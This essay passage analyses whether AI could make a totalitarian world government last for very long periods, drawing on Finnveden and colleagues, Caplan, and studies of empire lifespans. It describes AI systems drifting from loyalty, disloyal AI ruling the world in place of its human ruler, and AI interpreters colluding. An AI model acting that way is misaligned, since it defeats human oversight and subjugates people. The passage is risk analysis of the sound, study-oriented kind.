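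That would have been far too expensive when they wrote. They cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, or around six times world output. Computing would have to become about 600 times cheaper for the cost to fall to 1 per cent of output. They cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and at those rates this would take between 11 and 36 years. Economic growth would shorten the wait, and Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to watch people so closely.

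Finnveden and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, wants to keep it, and can produce any number of loyal AI systems. An actor in that position would already have solved most of the problems of supply, policing and administration. They say they are mainly discussing what is feasible, not how likely it is.

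They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure that AI would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, since it could simply stop changing. If nobody learns to make AI loyal, they expect that disloyal AI would probably end up ruling the world in place of the human ruler, and the people he ruled would still not be free.

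### What ended earlier regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion about world government without relying on AI. He asks, in extracts from his essay *The Totalitarian Threat* published by Econlib (2005), whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended when Germany lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao died.

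Caplan thinks such regimes can last only if each generation of leaders chooses successors who share its beliefs. That is difficult while freer countries exist, because future leaders who learn about those countries may lose faith in their own system, and a regime that keeps them from learning may fall dangerously far behind. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice while shielding most of its people from outside influences, and it has stayed very poor. A world ruler could isolate everyone without falling behind another country. Caplan therefore thinks the greatest dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government, and an AI that ruled the world would bring both.

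Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on the extracts at Econlib, pointed out that a world despot would have no external enemy, a common excuse for taking extraordinary powers. This might make it harder to turn an elected world government into a dictatorship. The lack of an external enemy would matter less to a conqueror who already had those powers, and he could invent an enemy at home.

The evidence on succession is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, which is plausible because so many dictators lose power before they would die of old age. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. At that rate, an emperor had about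 a 3 per cent chance of ruling for fifty years.

These figures measure how long a ruler lasts, but Caplan is interested in what happens to the ruler's policies afterwards. An emperor could die after ten years and leave the empire much as it was. An AI would help a ruler in both respects if it could protect him from his rivals while he lived and carry on his policies after he died.

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5 per cent per century, which fits the 80,000 Hours estimate of below 1 per cent over roughly the next hundred years. Both figures are guesses, and 80,000 Hours knew of Caplan's. If AI makes such a government possible within decades, Caplan's figure would allow for a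 much higher risk this century.

Empires usually outlast their rulers, but not by enough to suggest that one could last millions of years. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Old empires were as likely to collapse in a given year as young ones. If the same were true of an AI-run empire, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

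A later study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), covered 324 premodern states and found that the risk of collapse did change with age, rising during a state's first 200 years and then levelling off. Some states lasted for millennia. One of the researchers, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside the society.

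An AI-run world would be so unlike these states that their average lifespan is a poor guide to how long it would last. It would have no neighbours to invade it and no need to train a new generation of officials. But if internal weaknesses determine whether a state survives a shock, much of the danger would remain even without foreign enemies.

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need an annual risk of collapse of about 0.07 per cent, roughly a seventh of the risk for Arbesman's empires. For a million years, the risk would have to be another thousand times lower, far below what any human institution has achieved.

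Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution could start out less stable than that. It could secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. If its annual risk of collapse began at 1 per cent and halved every twenty years for ever, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of never collapsing. If the risk began at 5 per cent instead, the chance would be about 24 per cent. Most of the danger would therefore come in the first few decades, when the ruler would still need many people and would know least about how his AI behaved.

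But the risk would probably not keep halving for ever. If it never fell below 0.01 per cent a year, a regime that survived the early danger would still have at most an even chance of lasting another 7,000 years. It would be likely to last millions of years only if nearly every source of failure disappeared, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

### What could still bring it down

New technology has often changed societies in ways their rulers did not expect. Farming brought large groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could survive such changes because no invention would give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overcome it. They are less certain about cybersecurity,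 since an attack that would cause only local problems in a divided world might cause worldwide ones in a centralised system.

AI might also speed up political and technological change. If change came ten times faster, dangers that took 220 years to destroy an ancient empire might destroy a modern one in 22. A ruler could slow this change by banning research, but his scientists would then be less likely to discover a weakness before an enemy did.

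If the founders described their goal poorly, error correction that stored it perfectly would preserve the mistake too. The meaning of a goal may also become unclear as the world changes. An AI told to preserve a religion would have to decide whether a reformed version still counted, and the founders might have disagreed about that too. A fresh copy of the original mind could help interpret the goal, but it would first have to learn about the new world, and its answer might depend on who had taught it.

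Such mistakes might not end the AI's rule. An institution that misread its founders could keep enforcing its misreading for a very long time, because its inspectors would be checking for the wrong thing. A human ruler who was still in charge could notice the problem and change the instructions, but if he could also change his mind about everything else, his goals would not be locked in.

Natural disasters seem a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a million years would be about 63 per cent. Machines would be less vulnerable than people, because they can't catch a biological disease and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun for several years. But a ruler who wanted living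 subjects would have to feed them through those years, or face a starving population while much of his equipment was damaged.

An AI-run order might also split. If the AI in each region interpreted the founders' goals for itself, small differences could grow until two regions were in conflict, with each AI convinced that it was the loyal one. Finnveden and colleagues propose that a central authority interpret the goals for everyone. Because that would create a single point of failure, they suggest using several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on them. Those interpreters would have more power than any general under an ordinary dictator, and the ruler would again have to worry that they might be colluding.
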